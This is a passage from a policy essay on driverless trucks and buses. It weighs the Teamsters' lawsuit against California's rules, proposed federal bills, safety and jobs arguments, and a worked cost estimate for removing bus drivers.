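The union also argues that the public had too little input, but this argument is less convincing. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* lists three comment periods between April 2025 and February 2026, 75 days in all. In *California regulators rushed their decision on driverless trucks, Teamsters' lawsuit says* (2026), William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that calling the decision too fast was "revisionist history". But this does not answer the union's main claim, because people can comment for 75 days and still lack a proper estimate of the costs.

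If the Teamsters win, the DMV may have to do the assessment and adopt the rules again, though the judge would not have decided whether a truck is safer with a human aboard. Heavy automated trucks, including those with safety drivers, could be off California's roads until the DMV readopts the rules.

Senator Markey's office (2026) announced on 31 March that he was working on federal legislation to set standards for latency and for the location and qualifications of remote assistants, with strict reporting requirements. He had not yet introduced the bill, which as outlined would not require a human aboard. The reporting requirements would probably be the most valuable part, since all seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their assistants intervene.

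Another federal bill, the SELF DRIVE Act, would have the opposite effect. Representative Bob Latta introduced it on 5 February 2026. As FreightWaves' *2026 AV bill a game changer for heavy trucking* (2026) explains, the draft would override state restrictions on automated vehicles and prohibit any requirement that driverless freight trucks have steering wheels or pedals. If it passed in that form, it could undo much of California's system and would probably stop states from requiring a safety driver in every truck. Latta's two earlier versions, which left out trucks, never became law.

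### Unions and owner-drivers on safety

Peter Finn, co-chair of Teamsters California, argues that automated vehicles cannot deal with the unexpected. Finn cites robotaxis that blocked emergency crews and a power cut in San Francisco that left Waymo's cars stuck in the road. These failures were stoppages, not crashes, and a person able to drive the vehicle away could have resolved many of them. Waymo's low crash rate is also hard to reconcile with Finn's claim that the system fails completely whenever anything goes wrong.

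Todd Spencer, OOIDA's president, makes a more careful case in Land Line's *Autonomous vehicles under fire for safety concerns, lack of transparency*. He argues that driverless trucks have not yet been shown to be safe at scale, across varied terrain, weather and traffic, and that the public cannot check their safety because reporting is voluntary. Aurora's half a million driverless miles are indeed too few to establish whether the trucks are safe at that scale.

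Developers can reply that nobody can demonstrate safety at scale without first operating at scale. Taken literally, Spencer's standard would keep driverless trucks off the road permanently. A regulator can avoid this by letting fleets grow in steps and publishing what happens at each step. California has begun to collect suitable data, including hard braking and every case in which a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue by itself.

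Spencer also warns that foreign adversaries might gain remote access to a truck and use it as a weapon. A person aboard would help only if the truck had controls that physically override the software, and some designs may not. Limiting what remote staff can do protects the truck more directly, because an intruder who takes over a remote assistant's desk cannot steer from it if it has no steering function. The vehicle's own software still needs protection, which California requires companies to cover in their safety case.

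### Jobs

In their complaint, the Teamsters warn that self-driving trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 driving jobs in California. Bonk gives the union's figure as around 400,000, while the Los Angeles Times reports that freight trucking employs more than 130,000 drivers in the state. The figures may cover different groups of workers, but the range is a reason not to rely on any one of them.

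Jeff Farrah, who heads the developers' trade association, told a Senate committee that anyone driving a truck today will be able to retire as a truck driver, according to Land Line's *Recent incidents in Texas show need for AV laws*. Aurora's plans support his claim for the next few years. If the company reached its goal of 30,000 trucks by 2030 and each drove 200,000 miles a year, they would cover 6 billion miles, about 3% of the 195 billion that American trucks drive each year.

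But a driver who is 25 now might retire in the 2060s, and Farrah cannot know what the industry will look like then. Long motorway routes are the easiest to automate, so drivers who specialise in them could lose work while local drivers remain in demand.

Protecting jobs is a legitimate reason for a law, but it calls for a different law than safety does. Retraining or a levy on driverless freight could protect drivers' incomes without paying someone to watch software. If a legislature requires a safety driver mainly to preserve employment, it will have no reason to remove the requirement when the software improves, and those drivers will spend their shifts monitoring it, a task humans do badly.

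### Driver shortages and passenger care

Bus companies tend to see reasons both to remove the driver and to keep somebody aboard. They want to run services for which they cannot find drivers, but they know that passengers need help.

A rule that requires a safety driver does not ease a driver shortage, since the company must still recruit and train a driver. Requiring an attendant instead is a better compromise, because that job should be easier to fill. Remote supervision could then cover services for which the company cannot find an attendant.

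Unions have a good reply to claims of a driver shortage. OOIDA has long argued that American trucking has enough people willing to drive but lacks decent pay and conditions, and the same may be true of a bus company that loses drivers to better-paid work. Higher wages would fill some vacancies, but they would also raise the cost of every journey, and a rural council with a fixed budget might have to cut bus services.

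### Developers and the passive human

Developers argue that an ADS must be safe by itself before the driver is removed, and that a human who only watches adds little after that. Aurora takes this view of its observers, who never drove. The experiments on attention lend considerable support to this argument, as do calculations of the time available to react to sudden hazards.

A safety driver is most valuable while the ADS still makes mistakes that develop slowly enough to correct, and outsiders have little means of knowing when that period is over. The company decides when to remove the driver based on its own tests, and it gains financially from deciding early. Waymo's cars still entered construction zones after driving many millions of miles without anyone aboard.

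This argument therefore supports removing safety drivers in stages, with an outside check at each stage, as California requires, rather than letting each developer choose the date alone. Because it concerns only preventing collisions, it does not justify removing an attendant.

### What removing a bus driver saves

Christian Wolmar, a British transport journalist who has long been sceptical of driverless vehicles, argues in *The useless bus* (August 2026) that removing the driver saves too little money to be worthwhile. He puts the saving at about £75,000 a year per bus. That is about £17 an hour if the bus runs 12 hours a day, 360 days a year.

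The saving shrinks as soon as the company employs anyone else. Suppose that staffing one desk in the control room costs as much as staffing one driver's seat, and that an attendant costs 80% as much. The annual saving in pounds is then

S = 75,000 × (1 − 0.8k − 1/n)

Here k is the share of the bus's working hours with an attendant aboard, and n is the number of buses each remote operator covers.

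| Staffing | Saving per bus per year |
|---|---|
| Attendant on every trip, 5 buses per operator | £0 |
| Attendant for a third of the hours, 5 buses per operator | £40,000 |
| Nobody aboard, 5 buses per operator | £60,000 |
| Nobody aboard, 20 buses per operator | £71,250 |

The company also has to pay for the automation. If the sensors and computers cost £150,000 and last ten years, and software, maps and maintenance cost £15,000 a year, the total is £30,000 a year. A bus with an attendant on every trip would then cost £30,000 a year more than an ordinary one, while a bus with nobody aboard would cost £30,000 less. These equipment costs are invented, and real ones may be much higher at first and lower later.

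The table also shows that a company saves little by assigning more buses to each remote operator. Going from 5 to 20 buses per operator saves £11,250 per bus, far less than the £60,000 it would cost to put an attendant on every trip. A company that already runs its buses with nobody aboard can therefore afford to staff its control room generously.

Wolmar's argument is strongest on busy routes. If 30 people board each hour, the driver costs about 58p per passenger, and a full bus needs an attendant more than most buses do. On a quiet route with five passengers an hour, the driver costs about £3.50 per passenger, so the service's existence could depend on automation. Passengers are also most likely to be alone on the bus on these quiet routes.

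The best reply to Wolmar is that companies could switch to smaller buses. They use large ones partly because a driver costs the same whatever the size of the vehicle. Replacing one large bus with two small ones would halve the wait for passengers but add £75,000 a year for the second driver. If the buses were driverless and each remote operator handled five, the second bus would add £15,000 a year in staff costs, plus the cost of the vehicle and its automation. Small buses with a seat for everyone would also reduce the danger of hard braking, although a busy corridor would need a great many of them.

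The calculation is more favourable for long-distance trucks. They need no attendant, so the owner saves more of the driver's wages. If Aurora's estimate of the time saved is right, the owner can also get almost twice as much work out of the same truck on a route as long as Fort Worth to Phoenix.
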